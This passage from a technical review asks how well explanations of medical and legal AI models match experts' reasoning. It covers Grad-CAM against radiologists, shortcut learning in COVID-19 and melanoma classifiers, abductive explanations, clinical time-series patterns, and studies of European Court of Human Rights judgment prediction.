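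Two radiologists outlined the findings on a test set of 668 images, and their outlines served as the reference. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. Their scores against the reference measure how closely one group of experts matches another. Both groups knew which findings were present. The main scores cover only the images where the network also detected the finding, to avoid penalising the maps for the network's wrong diagnoses.

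### Heat maps and radiologists' outlines

Grad-CAM, applied to the DenseNet121 network, generally did best. The table compares it with the second group of radiologists, using figures from the July 2022 version of the paper.

| | Overlap with the outline | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap | Grad-CAM 26.6% worse | Grad-CAM 29.4% worse |
| Gap for lung lesions | 76.2% worse | 65.9% worse |
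| Findings where radiologists were clearly better | 5 | 7 |
| Findings where Grad-CAM was clearly better | 2 | 0 |
| No clear difference | 3 | 3 |

A network can be very good at detecting a finding and still produce a map that locates it poorly. For support devices, the network scored 0.969 at separating images with and without them, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet the maps' average overlap with the outlined devices was 0.163, and the hottest point fell on a device in only 36% of cases.

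Grad-CAM's overlap was lower for findings that were small relative to the image, long and thin, or irregular in shape (filling little of the smallest rectangle around them). Its scores did not clearly change with the number of separate patches in a finding, but the radiologists' lead over it in the pointing game grew as the number of patches increased.

Saporta and colleagues suspect the cause is Grad-CAM's low resolution. Grad-CAM computes its map on a grid of 14 by 14 cells and stretches it over an X-ray of about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels. If the X-ray is 40 centimetres across, each cell is nearly 3 centimetres wide, so a small lesion fits inside one cell and neighbouring patches merge into one blob. Low resolution can't be the whole explanation, because methods that score individual pixels generally did worse than Grad-CAM. Three of these methods produced maps so speckled that the researchers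 blurred them before measuring overlap.

Grad-CAM beat the radiologists on two findings, atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung) and consolidation (fluid or other material filling the air spaces). For consolidation, its overlap with the reference was 56% better. Both findings can have vague edges, so the radiologists probably disagreed about where the edges were. Grad-CAM had no significant advantage in the pointing game, where the exact edge matters much less. Even for an enlarged heart, the finding on which the radiologists agreed most, the second group's overlap with the reference was only 0.72.

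Some of a radiologist's reasons are hard to outline on an image. She recognises air around a lung partly because normal lung markings are missing near the ribs, and she rules out fluid when its usual pattern is absent. A heat map can highlight the right area without showing whether the network responded to something present or something absent.

A hospital running a single network should also expect lower scores than these. For each finding, the researchers averaged the maps from ten saved versions of the network, and the best single version had lower overlap on all ten findings.

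Maps tended to match the outlines better when the network was more confident, and Saporta and colleagues suggest that the maps may be safer to use in those cases. The rank correlation between confidence and agreement was only 0.285 across all findings, though it reached 0.69 for fluid around the lungs. In newer comparisons of saliency methods, such as the one by Karagoz and colleagues, no method was clearly best either.

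A poor match can be the fault of the network or of the saliency map, and Saporta and colleagues worry most that a hospital will reject a sound network because of a bad map. They conclude that saliency maps are not yet reliable enough to validate a model's individual decisions. Many large vendors of chest X-ray software nevertheless use saliency methods to show where a finding is.

### What altered images revealed

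Researchers can also change an image to find out what a network uses. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examined networks trained in the same way as many published COVID-19 detectors. The X-rays of infected and uninfected patients came from two different sources, so the networks could use any difference between the sources as a shortcut. The networks were highly accurate on new images from the same sources but much less accurate on images from other hospitals.

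Saliency maps showed that the networks relied partly on the lungs, but also on the lettering that marks the left or right side of the body and on the edges of the image. DeGrave and colleagues then trained a generative network to make X-rays from the uninfected group look like those from the infected group, and the reverse. Its changes included the lettering and the edges, which confirmed that these differed between the two groups. They also warn that a test at another hospital can miss a shortcut, because the same shortcut may work there.

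*Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI and the expertise of physicians* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) examines five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions that look like it. A generative model altered each picture until the classifier changed its answer, but kept the rest of the picture similar. Dermatologists then compared the versions and described the differences in medical terms.

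| Task | Features that match medical practice | Features that do not |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 on chest X-rays | Changes in the lungs | Side markers and other lettering, edges of the image |
| Melanoma on skin images | Pattern of pigment in the lesion | Texture of the surrounding skin, colour balance of the picture |

A saliency map might not have exposed the classifier's reliance on colour balance, which affects both the lesion and the skin around it. The altered pictures show what changed as well as where, but several things may change at once. If a lesion becomes darker and the skin around it pinker, a dermatologist can describe both changes, but someone has to alter each one separately to learn which changed the classifier's output.

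### Facts that guarantee a diagnosis

When the input is a table of facts about a patient, researchers can sometimes calculate exactly which facts were enough for the model's output. Sonna and Grastien (2026) do this in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning* with abductive explanations. An abductive explanation is a set of facts that guarantees the output regardless of the patient's other facts, and that would lose this guarantee if any fact were removed. Unlike LIME, this method does not approximate the model.

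Suppose a model diagnoses a heart attack whenever at least two of three signs are present: chest pain, an abnormal heart tracing, and raised troponin, a protein released by damaged heart muscle. A patient has all three. We can start with all the facts and try to drop them one at a time.

| Fact dropped | Facts left | Could a patient with these facts get a different output? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
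| Chest pain | Tracing, troponin | No | Leave it out |
| Tracing | Troponin | Yes | Put it back |
| Troponin | Tracing | Yes | Put it back |

The explanation is "abnormal tracing and raised troponin". Dropping the facts in a different order would give "chest pain and raised troponin" or "chest pain and abnormal tracing", which are equally valid. A patient can therefore have several abductive explanations, and they may differ in length.

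The next step is to compare the explanations with a critical property, a combination of facts that is enough for clinicians to make the diagnosis. Suppose clinicians regard the abnormal tracing and raised troponin as critical. Under Sonna and Grastien's strict definition, the model is aligned with clinicians on this patient only if it makes the diagnosis and every abductive explanation contains both facts. The model fails because chest pain can replace either fact in an explanation. Under their relaxed definition, one explanation containing both facts is enough, so the model passes. The relaxed definition seems fairer when a model has learned the clinicians' rule and other sound rules.

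Their procedure for testing a whole dataset first sets aside any critical case that the model gets wrong. For each of the others, it removes the critical facts and counts the case as misaligned if the remaining facts still guarantee the diagnosis. This is more lenient than the strict definition. In the example, chest pain alone does not guarantee the diagnosis, so the procedure would count the patient as aligned, even though two of the three explanations lack a critical fact.

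Sonna and Grastien applied the method to three datasets and three simple classifiers: a neural network with one layer, logistic regression, and a classifier trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

| Dataset | Critical property | Cases covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Few concave points on the cell nuclei and a low texture value | 180 | At best about 14% aligned (SGD) |
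| Heart disease | A woman with typical angina and no major vessels coloured by fluoroscopy | 37 | From about 14% misaligned (neural network) to under 6% (SGD) |
| Mental health | A combination of five survey answers | 16 | Not tested, because it covered too few people |

The classifiers diagnosed every critical case correctly in the first two datasets, so all the misalignment was in their reasons. In the breast data, the facts that mattered most often to the classifiers were not part of the critical property. In the heart data, the most important fact for two of the classifiers, the absence of coloured vessels, was part of it. Sonna and Grastien suggest that the way they prepared the data may also have helped, since they used clinical thresholds to turn the heart measurements into yes-or-no facts but used medians for the breast measurements, though they did not test this separately. The best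 and worst classifiers on heart disease differed by about three patients out of 37.

A more serious problem is that no clinician supplied the critical properties. Sonna and Grastien searched the training data for combinations that occurred only in positive cases, and they acknowledge that rules found this way need clinical validation. The labels also appear to be reversed. The breast dataset contains 357 benign tumours and 212 malignant ones, but the study counts 357 positive cases. The property it treats as proof of cancer is a smooth outline of the cell nuclei, which is typical of benign tumours. The heart property also looks reversed, because patients with no coloured vessels in these records usually don't have the disease. The percentages may still describe how the classifiers used these properties, but they are not evidence about agreement with doctors on critical symptoms.

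The mental health data presents a different difficulty, because the classifiers predicted whether a technology worker had sought treatment, which is not a diagnosis. For two of them, US citizenship was the fact that mattered in the largest number of positive cases, and for the neural network it was medical coverage. Both may be good predictors of who gets treatment, but a psychiatrist would not call either a symptom.

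Clinicians may also want more than a sufficient set of facts. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 15 cardiovascular professionals in Germany about a prototype that warns of worsening heart failure. Each saw three explanations of the same prediction for a real patient, based on seven clinical measurements. Most preferred the chart of Shapley values, which they found intuitive. They valued the counterfactual explanation because it suggested actions, although Haas and colleagues caution that a change that lowers the predicted risk may not be a suitable treatment. They found the third explanation, an anchor, too superficial. Anchors are short rules that nearly guarantee the model's output, so they are similar to abductive explanations.

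Such interviews measure plausibility, and one patient's case is a narrow basis for comparing methods. But few researchers ask clinicians. Haas and colleagues cite a review of 213 cardiac studies, of which almost half did not evaluate their explanations and only 11% used feedback from healthcare professionals.

### Clinical patterns in intensive care records

An intensive care record is harder to explain than a short table because the same measurements recur for days. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses records that cover 48 hours and more than 130 variables. Standard attribution methods score each measurement at each hour separately, whereas a doctor would more naturally say that the patient's kidneys began to fail on the second day.

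Their method searches for such patterns inside a trained model by learning a dictionary of 1,280 patterns that recur across patients. Each pattern involves a few variables and is active in up to four periods. A separate component picks the patterns that drive each patient's prediction. A language model then names each common pattern from examples. For one patient, the patterns included a rise in waste products in the blood together with low urine output, which the language model labelled acute kidney injury.

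The researchers compared the result with Integrated Gradients on 50 patients, half of them at high predicted risk of death. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote two short explanations for each patient, one based on the five most important patterns and their labels, and the other on the 75 measurements that Integrated Gradients scored highest. It had the patient's full record for both. Four specialists, each with at least ten years' experience, and another language model, GPT-4o, chose between the explanations on three criteria.

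| Criterion | Clinicians' majority: patterns / Integrated Gradients / tie | Language-model judge: patterns / Integrated Gradients / tie |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies clinical concepts | 39 / 4 / 7 | 33 / 15 / 2 |
| Useful for deciding what to do next | 23 / 9 / 18 | 32 / 18 / 0 |
| Faithful to its source | 4 / 4 / 42 | 15 / 11 / 24 |

For the first criterion, the judges decided which explanation identified groups of related changes instead of listing separate abnormalities. The new method was built to do this, so its large win is not surprising. In the last criterion, "faithful" had a narrower meaning than usual. The judges saw the patterns or scores given to the language model and decided which text reported them more accurately, so the 42 ties are not evidence of whether either method described the risk model correctly.

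All four clinicians favoured the new method overall but did not agree about individual patients. Their kappa was 0.04 for clinical concepts, 0.18 for usefulness and −0.06 for faithfulness. Yeo and colleagues attribute this partly to clinicians using ties differently, since one called 45 of the 50 faithfulness comparisons a tie and another called none. They point out that when two clinicians both chose a winner on clinical concepts, they agreed 68% of the time. But given how often each clinician favoured the new method, they would have agreed about 64% of the time even if their choices had been assigned to patients at random.

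The language-model judge had the same overall preferences as the clinicians on the first two criteria, but its average kappa with them on individual patients was between −0.03 and 0.08. It could therefore have replaced the panel for deciding which method was better overall on those criteria, but not for deciding which explanation was better for a given patient, where the clinicians could not have replaced one another either.

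Much of the new method's advantage came from the labels. When Yeo and colleagues removed them, the language-model judge preferred the patterns on clinical concepts in 24 cases and Integrated Gradients in 23. In another test, they restored the labels but let a language model group the Integrated Gradients measurements into concepts for each patient before writing the explanation. Integrated Gradients then won 39 to 11. The attributions had not changed, so the reversal came entirely from how the language model organised and worded them. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with strong medical knowledge can write a fluent explanation from any source.

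Their tests of the risk models themselves are more informative about faithfulness. They replaced the measurements that each method ranked highest with the patient's nearest other values for the same variables, and recorded how much the prediction changed. The new method caused the largest average change in four of the five risk models. Its change was 0.086 in the first model, compared with 0.060 for Integrated Gradients, but only 0.016 in the fifth, compared with 0.067. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because its selecting component had been trained to find patterns whose removal would change the prediction.

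Another test checked whether the methods gave high scores to measurements that count as abnormal under SOFA, a standard scale of organ failure. Agreement of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The best average agreement for any method on any of the five models was 0.625. On one type of model, the new method's agreement ranged from 0.312, for predicting a long stay in one dataset, to 0.756, for predicting death in another.

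The reference includes only signs of illness, which makes a score below chance less alarming. If a model predicts that a patient will survive because she is alert and her kidneys are working, a faithful explanation should give high scores to these normal values, and each would count against the explanation. In Yeo and colleagues' example of a low-risk patient, the explanation cites full consciousness, a normal platelet count and steady urine output, all of which a doctor would accept as reasons for optimism.

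Making the patterns easier for doctors to recognise may have made them less faithful. During training, Yeo and colleagues encouraged each pattern to use variables from a single organ system. When they removed this constraint in one experiment, the change in prediction rose from 0.149 to 0.184, which suggests the patterns captured more of what the model used. But the share of patterns with at least two variables from the same system fell from 91.9% to 36.9%. One of the new patterns combined a kidney measurement, the patient's eye-opening score and insulin, and the researchers did not give it a clinical name.

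## How well do explanations match the reasoning of lawyers and judges?

Researchers who model court decisions usually give the model the facts of a case, taken from the published judgment, and have it predict the ruling. *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (2021) lists the four parts of a typical Swiss judgment: an introduction naming the judges and parties, the facts, the considerations (where the court applies the law and cites earlier rulings), and the ruling itself. Only the facts go into the model. A model that needed the considerations would be much less useful, because the court has done most of its work by the time they are written. Clerks estimated that, outside criminal cases, the considerations take 85% of the drafting time and the facts 10%.

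An explanation of such a model can therefore point only to facts. A judge's reasons are mostly in the considerations, which connect the facts to a legal rule and to earlier cases, so the task makes some mismatch between the explanation and the judge's reasons inevitable.

The written facts of a case also tend to reveal the outcome. Medvedeva, Ustun and colleagues pointed out in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications of the European Court of Human Rights* (2021) that almost all these systems use data that became available only after the court had ruled, and that knowing the outcome may influence how someone writes up the facts. T.Y.S.S, Xu and colleagues explain in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022) that court staff in Strasbourg draft the facts during the proceedings but do not finalise them until the judges have decided.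 The judgment may then emphasise the national authorities' failures if it finds a violation, or their efforts if it does not.

Some case facts leak the outcome more directly. For *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), annotators checked case facts from the UK Employment Tribunal for statements that reveal the result, such as a remark that the tribunal had struck out the claim.

If the Court's decision leaks into its account of the facts, it can raise agreement as well as accuracy. For example, the facts might mention that the police never questioned two witnesses. A lawyer might well mark this as a reason for finding a violation, but it may be in the text only because the Court had already decided that the investigation was inadequate. A model that had only learned to recognise a critical tone could highlight the same passage, and its explanation would be counted as agreeing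 with the lawyer's.

Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, found that only about 7% of the papers they surveyed actually predicted court decisions. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) gives the count as 12 of 171. Prediction is harder from documents written before the outcome. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) uses only such filings to forecast a win, a loss or a settlement. The forecasts were right for about 60% of documents, compared with 45% for always choosing the most common outcome. The most confident forecasts of a win or a loss were right 95 to 97% of the time, but only about 5% of documents could be forecast with that much confidence.

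### Conditions that accurate networks missed

With real judgments, nobody has a complete list of the correct reasons. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, avoided this difficulty by generating cases from rules they knew. Their first set of rules came from a 1993 experiment on a fictional benefit that pays pensioners' expenses for visiting a spouse in hospital. An applicant qualifies only if all six conditions hold:

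- She is at least 60, or he is at least 65.
- The applicant has paid four of the last five contributions.
- The applicant is married to the patient.
- The applicant is not absent from the UK.
- The applicant has no more than about £3,000 in capital.
- The applicant lives less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is staying there, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

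Each case had 12 relevant features and 52 irrelevant ones. Steging and colleagues trained small neural networks on these cases and tested them on new ones. They then built test sets in which every applicant met all the conditions except possibly one, so a network could do well only if it had learned that condition. They compare this to testing one component of a program at a time.

| Test cases | Trained on 2,400 cases | Trained on 50,000 cases |
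|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mix | 99% | 99.8% |
| Ineligible applicants fail exactly one condition | 71–73% | 81–83% |
| Only age and sex decide | 50–53% | 60–65% |
| Only distance and type of patient decide | 50% | 64–67% |

The networks trained on 2,400 cases had learned almost nothing about the age and distance conditions. On the age test, they scored lower than the 57.5% they would have got by calling every applicant ineligible. They were so accurate on the ordinary mix because most ineligible applicants failed several conditions at once, 4.1 on average in the 1993 data. In those data, checking only four of the six conditions gave the right answer for 98.95% of applicants.

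Steging and colleagues fixed the problem by training the networks on 50,000 cases in which each ineligible applicant failed exactly one condition, so the networks could no longer rely on the other failures. One network then scored 98.5% on the age test and 97.2% on the distance test.

The second set of rules came from a real law, Dutch tort law, which requires someone who commits a wrongful act to repair the damage if five conditions hold. One is imputability, which means the law can hold the person responsible because of fault, a statute or common opinion. Steging and colleagues described cases by ten yes-or-no facts, which allow 1,024 combinations. Networks trained on all 1,024 combinations applied the law perfectly or almost perfectly. Networks trained on 500 cases, covering about 35% of the combinations, still scored 98 to 99% on an ordinary test but largely ignored imputability.

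Steging and colleagues report that when the act could not be imputed to the person, the network with three hidden layers wrongly predicted a duty to repair 87.5% of the time. Only one in eight cases in the imputability test lacked imputability, so the networks' 91 to 94% accuracy on the whole test implies a lower error rate for those cases, between about half and three quarters. Either rate would be unacceptable to a defendant who was not responsible, and the ordinary accuracy does not reveal either one.

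These tests do not use an explanation method, so an unfaithful explanation cannot distort the result. However, someone must be able to write the law as exact conditions and generate cases from them, which is much harder for a right such as respect for private life.

### Paragraphs that a human rights lawyer would mark

Most studies of real cases use judgments from the European Court of Human Rights, which publishes them with the facts in numbered paragraphs. In *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021) trained models to predict from these facts which articles of the European Convention the applicant had accused the state of breaching, an easier task than predicting the ruling. One part of the model selected paragraphs, and another made the prediction from those paragraphs alone. Training pushed the first part to select about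 30% of the text.

A lawyer with experience of the Court read 50 test cases and marked the paragraphs that clearly supported an allegation. If he had marked ten paragraphs in a case, Chalkidis and colleagues took the model's ten highest-ranked paragraphs and calculated the share he had also marked. This share averaged 53.6% for the best model and 35.1% for random selection. Random selection scored that high because the lawyer had marked 36% of all the paragraphs.

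On these 50 cases, the model predicted the allegations almost as well as the lawyer did from the same facts (an F1 of 87.6 against 92.3), although nearly half of its top paragraphs were ones he had not marked. Some of its choices were poor, such as treating mentions of medical examinations as support for allegations of torture, and mentions of appeals to higher courts as support for allegations of unlawful detention, even when the text contained no concrete evidence of either.

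The length limit also forced some disagreement. In *Knežević v. Croatia*, a case about pre-trial detention, the lawyer marked 10 of the 15 paragraphs and the model selected 5. Even if all five had been among his ten, recall would have been only 0.5 and F1 0.67. The lawyer said that part of what he had marked could be enough to justify an allegation.

Chalkidis and colleagues also compared the models with a cheaper reference, the paragraphs of fact that the judges cited in their reasoning. The best model scored 45.1% and random selection 30.2%. The lawyer found this reference incomplete, and some paragraphs were cited for technical reasons, such as a note that a national court had rejected the applicant's claim. The methods nevertheless ranked in the same order as they did against the lawyer's markings, so the judges' citations may be good enough for choosing between methods when hiring a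 lawyer to read thousands of cases is too expensive.

The model could also base predictions on paragraphs it had not selected. When it received only those paragraphs, its F1 fell from 72.8 to 55.9, still far above the 30.8 of a random classifier. Each paragraph's internal representation also contained information from its neighbours, so the part of the model that made the prediction may have had information about paragraphs that were meant to be hidden from it.

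### Removing shortcuts with an adversary

T.Y.S.S and colleagues found several shortcuts in the Strasbourg data. In one widely used collection, the cases with a violation differed from those without one in ways unrelated to human rights.

| Training cases | Violation | No violation |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 55 sentences | 35 sentences |
| First paragraph number in the text | 6.1 on average | 1.8 on average |
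| Contain the word "represented" | 17% | 68% |

The main cause was that 2,608 of the 3,549 "no violation" cases were inadmissible. The Court had rejected them for reasons such as a missed deadline, without considering whether anyone had violated the Convention. In an inadmissible case, the facts usually start with a stock sentence that gives the applicant's name, nationality and legal representative. In other judgments, this information is in an earlier section that the collection leaves out, so the paragraph numbers in their facts start higher.

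The models had learned these differences. Adding the word "represented" to the facts of a violation case could flip the prediction. When T.Y.S.S and colleagues deleted the paragraph numbers from the test cases, the F1 score of a model trained with those numbers fell from 81 to 51. The cases also came from different mixes of states, so a model could use the respondent state as a clue, which judges may not do.

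To find further shortcuts, the researchers trained very shallow decision trees to predict the outcome from single words. They listed the words the trees used, deleted them, trained new trees, and repeated this. One of the researchers, a specialist in the Court's law, then sorted the words into legally relevant and spurious ones, which took her much less time than marking up cases would have. For predicting whether there was any violation, the spurious words included "represented", "national", "practising" and "lawyer".

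Her standard was strict. She counted a word as relevant only if it could enter legal reasoning by itself. She rejected "religious", for example, because the legally important word is "freedom". The list of spurious words for predicting the applicant's allegations included "detained", though a lawyer might reasonably take that word as a clue to an allegation about the right to liberty.

Deleting every spurious word would damage the text, and a respondent state or a text length is not a word that anyone can delete. T.Y.S.S and colleagues instead used adversarial training, which teaches the network to discard the unwanted information. One part of the network, the feature extractor $F$, turns the text $x$ into a list of numbers, and a classifier $C$ predicts the outcome $y$ from those numbers. The researchers added small networks called discriminators. From the same numbers, one discriminator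 tries to guess the respondent state, another the length of the text, and another which spurious words it contains. Each discriminator $D_k$ learns to guess its shortcut $y_k$ as well as it can, while the extractor and classifier learn to minimise

$$L\bigl(C(F(x)),y\bigr)-\sum_k\lambda_k\,L\bigl(D_k(F(x)),y_k\bigr)$$

The first term is the error in predicting the outcome. The second is the discriminators' error, which has a minus sign because the extractor is trained to increase it. The weights $\lambda_k$ set how much the second term counts. A gradient reversal layer lets all the parts train together. It passes the extractor's numbers to the discriminator unchanged, but reverses the sign of the correction that comes back. If one of the numbers reveals that the case is against Russia, training makes the discriminator rely on that number and makes the extractor change it so that it reveals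 less.

T.Y.S.S and colleagues scored each paragraph with Integrated Gradients and measured agreement as Chalkidis and colleagues had, by the share of top-ranked paragraphs that an expert had marked. For three of the four tasks, they used the markings made by the lawyer in the earlier study. For the first task, their own specialist marked new cases.

| The model predicts | Random | Ordinary training | Paragraph numbers deleted | Adversarial training as well |
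|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether there was any violation | 28.2% | 29.7% | 31.5% | 34.5% |
| Which articles the applicant invoked | 36.7% | 39.1% | 41.5% | 44.8% |
| Which articles the state violated | 36.7% | 40.1% | 41.9% | 46.0% |
| The same, given the articles invoked | 36.7% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 44.9% |

Agreement rose by about 4 to 6 points in total, and accuracy hardly changed. The gain is small, but the ordinary models were only 2 to 5 points better than random selection, so the margin over chance at least roughly doubled. With 50 cases per task, each score has a standard error of about 3 points. The part of the gain due to adversarial training was statistically significant on three of the four test sets, but not on the last task in the table.

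In the first task, the same specialist chose the spurious words and marked the reference, which could have favoured the method. The gains on the other three tasks are more convincing because a different lawyer marked those cases.

More than half of the top paragraphs were still ones the lawyers had not marked. T.Y.S.S and colleagues suspect the models had switched to subtler shortcuts that neither the decision trees nor the specialist had found. A discriminator's failure to recover the information also does not prove it is gone, since a more powerful one might succeed. Some of the mismatch comes from the lawyers' markings themselves, because two specialists in the Court's law agree only weakly about which words in a case matter.

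### Precedent as an explanation

Highlighting facts may be the wrong kind of explanation for lawyers, who justify a conclusion largely by comparing the case with earlier ones. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) describes how older legal reasoning systems imitated this in American trade secret disputes. One side cites the most similar case that it wants the court to follow. The other side points out a relevant difference between the cases or cites a counterexample. The first side then tries to show that the difference does not matter.

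In his example, a company sues a competitor that bribed one of its employees. The company had taken measures to protect its secret, but it had told some outsiders, and anyone could work the secret out by taking the product apart. The company cites an earlier case in which a plaintiff with similar security measures won despite having told outsiders. The competitor replies that the earlier defendant had used deception and it had not. The company answers that bribery is just as improper. The competitor then cites a case in which the defendant won despite bribery, and the company points out that that plaintiff had taken no security measures.

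A heat map over the facts could highlight the bribe, the security measures and the disclosure, and a lawyer might mark the same three. But the heat map could not show that the security measures outweighed the disclosure, or which earlier decision established this. Bench-Capon also warns that listing every possible comparison overwhelms the reader. He would group the comparisons by legal issue, so that readers can skip the difference between bribery and deception when both sides accept that the means were improper.

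In *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, Valvoda and Cotterell (2024) asked whether neural networks use earlier cases as judges do. A network can learn precedents only from its training cases, so they applied Koh and Liang's influence functions, which estimate how the error on a new case would change if a given training case had more weight in training. They used these estimates to rank more than 8,000 earlier Strasbourg cases by their influence on each prediction. They then compared the ranking with two lists of precedents: the cases the judges had cited, and the much longer list of all cases in which applicants had invoked the same articles.

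They also sorted the precedents by outcome. A precedent counts as applied if the new case ended the same way and as distinguished if it ended differently. A precedent is positive if the Court found a violation in it and negative if an applicant alleged one but the Court found none. The table gives the rank correlations for the network that had the highest one. That network predicted outcomes with an F1 of 0.67.

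| Type of precedent | All cases with the same articles | Cases the judges cited |
|---|---|---|
| Applied, positive | 0.180 | 0.013 |
| Applied, negative | 0.027 | 0.003 |
| Distinguished, positive | −0.026 | −0.003 |
| Distinguished, negative | −0.023 | −0.002 |

The correlation of 0.18 is weak, and it is also the least surprising kind of match, because almost any classifier will predict a violation of an article more confidently after training on other violations of the same article. This takes no legal reasoning, and many of those cases have little in common with the new one. Distinguishing a precedent is harder, because the judge has to see why two similar cases deserve different outcomes. The network in the table showed no sign of doing this. Two others, which had learned to tell a rejected allegation from one that nobody had made, showed faint signs of it, with correlations of at most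 0.020 for distinguished precedents. Valvoda and Cotterell think that this type of network seems to use such precedents for most articles, but not for the right to a fair trial, which has the most cases.

The figures for cited cases look worse than they are. Judges cite only a tiny fraction of earlier cases, which puts a low ceiling on the correlation. If a share $p$ of the earlier cases are cited and a network ranks every one of them above all the others, the rank correlation is

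$$\rho_{\max}=\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

For a judgment that cites 8 of 8,000 earlier cases, the highest possible correlation is only about 0.05. A correlation of 0.013 is still poor compared with that maximum. A better test would be how often the cited cases appear near the top of the network's ranking.

Better predictions did not come with better agreement. With all types of precedent combined, the most accurate of the four networks (F1 0.68) had a correlation of 0.085 and the least accurate (F1 0.64) had 0.137, though four networks are too few to establish a trend. Some of the mismatch may also come from the method, because influence functions are approximations and are less reliable for large networks than for the simple digit classifier on which Koh and Liang checked them.

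Valvoda and Cotterell suggest building retrieval of precedents into the model, so that it has to select the cases it relies on. This fits the finding in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* that the outcomes of comparable earlier cases were the strongest predictor. It also fits the results of *NyayaRAG* (2025), in which a language model wrote out reasons for decisions in Indian cases. Explanations written from the facts alone were not legally persuasive, and experts rated them higher when the model also had the relevant statutes.

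Experts can then check each legal step separately. In *JPO* (2026), three legal experts judged four steps in 800 criminal cases without knowing which model had produced each step. They accepted 88% of the best model's statements of fact, 81% of its choices of legal article, 77% of its charges and 70% of its sentences. An overall score would not have shown that the model was weakest at sentencing.

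### Extracts put before a second lawyer

Earlier studies of highlighted facts had mostly measured how much a model's passages overlapped with a lawyer's. Namazov and colleagues also used highlighted facts, but they gave the passages to a second lawyer and asked whether the passages made a case.

Namazov and colleagues first corrected the data. The older collection that T.Y.S.S and colleagues had criticised labelled 3,549 training cases as "no violation", but only 652 of those labels were correct. Namazov and colleagues built a new collection without inadmissible cases and used 1,573 cases of each outcome. They based their classifier on LEGAL-BERT, a 2020 language model trained on legal texts. The classifier predicted whether there was a violation with an F1 of 0.77.

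They then extracted passages with two methods. MaRC searches for a mask over the text that selects a few connected words, which should preserve the prediction when kept and weaken it when removed. ISR scores the words with several attribution methods, including LIME, Integrated Gradients and attention weights, and tries passages of various lengths. For each case, it uses the combination of method and length that changes the classifier's output most when the passages are masked.

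The comparison with lawyers used ten cases in which the Court had found a violation, five of the right to a fair trial and five of the right to respect for private and family life. Expert A knew the article and the result and marked the facts that supported it. Expert B then received three sets of extracts for each case, from MaRC, from ISR and from Expert A, without the rest of the text. Expert B judged whether each set as a whole supported the finding of a violation and whether it was sufficient to infer one. Neither expert knew the cases beforehand. A team of four legal experts had refined the instructions using twelve other decisions.

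| | MaRC | ISR | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency (higher is better) | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Classifier's F1 from the extracts alone | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Cases where the extracts were neither supportive nor sufficient | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 | Not tested |

The first two rows are the usual tests of faithfulness by erasure, rescaled against a text with every word masked. MaRC did well on both, partly because its search favours passages that pass these tests. ISR was clearly better than random on comprehensiveness but barely better on sufficiency. Because MaRC's extracts tend to be longer, Namazov and colleagues also retrained the classifier after removing equal amounts of text. In that test, ISR did better than MaRC, and plain attention weights did better than both. The claim that the extracts were faithful is therefore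 better supported for MaRC than for ISR, but not secure for either.

Expert B complained mainly that the extracts made no sense. They included "stated that, based", a clause with no subject, and "non-enforcement (section 74)", which has no verb. Some began or ended right at the important legal fact. In *Malayevy v. Russia*, a case about eviction from a flat, ISR produced 25 fragments, such as "the neighbours . 11 . on 5", which Expert B called random words.

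The fragments may not be entirely random. Fourteen of the 25 contain a paragraph number, usually with the last word or two of one paragraph and the start of a date in the next. T.Y.S.S and colleagues had found that paragraph numbers were a powerful shortcut in the older collection. The new collection leaves out the inadmissible cases that caused most of that problem, but the numbers are still in the text, and the classifier may be using them. If so, the fragments accurately show what the classifier relied on, even though it is a bad basis for a prediction. They could also be an artefact of the attribution methods, which may give high scores to sentence boundaries regardless of content. Deleting the numbers and testing the classifier again would help to distinguish these possibilities.

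MaRC's extracts were sometimes more informative. In *Buľková v. Slovakia*, which concerned a lawsuit over the sale of a flat, they mention that the court repeatedly adjourned hearings because the defendant was absent, which is relevant to whether the proceedings took too long.

Expert A chose passages quite differently from both methods, marking 91 across the ten cases, compared with 108 from ISR and 168 from MaRC. Expert A's passages were mostly whole paragraphs or long parts of them, and they kept the events in order, which matters when judging whether a trial was fair. They were still shorter in total than MaRC's (about 4,000 words and word fragments against 5,200), and Expert B found them far more sufficient.

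The comparison slightly favoured Expert A's passages, which kept their capitals and punctuation. The automatic extracts were in lower case, with stray spaces and markers where the classifier could not read a character. Expert B could easily have guessed which extracts came from a machine, and would have found them harder to read even if the words had been well chosen. Extending every extract to the whole sentence would make the test of plausibility fairer, but would add words that the classifier may not have used.

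Most of the extracts would probably still be poor explanations if they were presented better. In preparation for the main study, legal experts read individual extracts from five other cases, with the surrounding text available. They judged that only 13 of MaRC's 159 extracts and 8 of ISR's 170 gave at least some support to the finding of a violation. Agreement between the experts was reasonable for MaRC (an alpha of 0.73) and lower for ISR (0.53).

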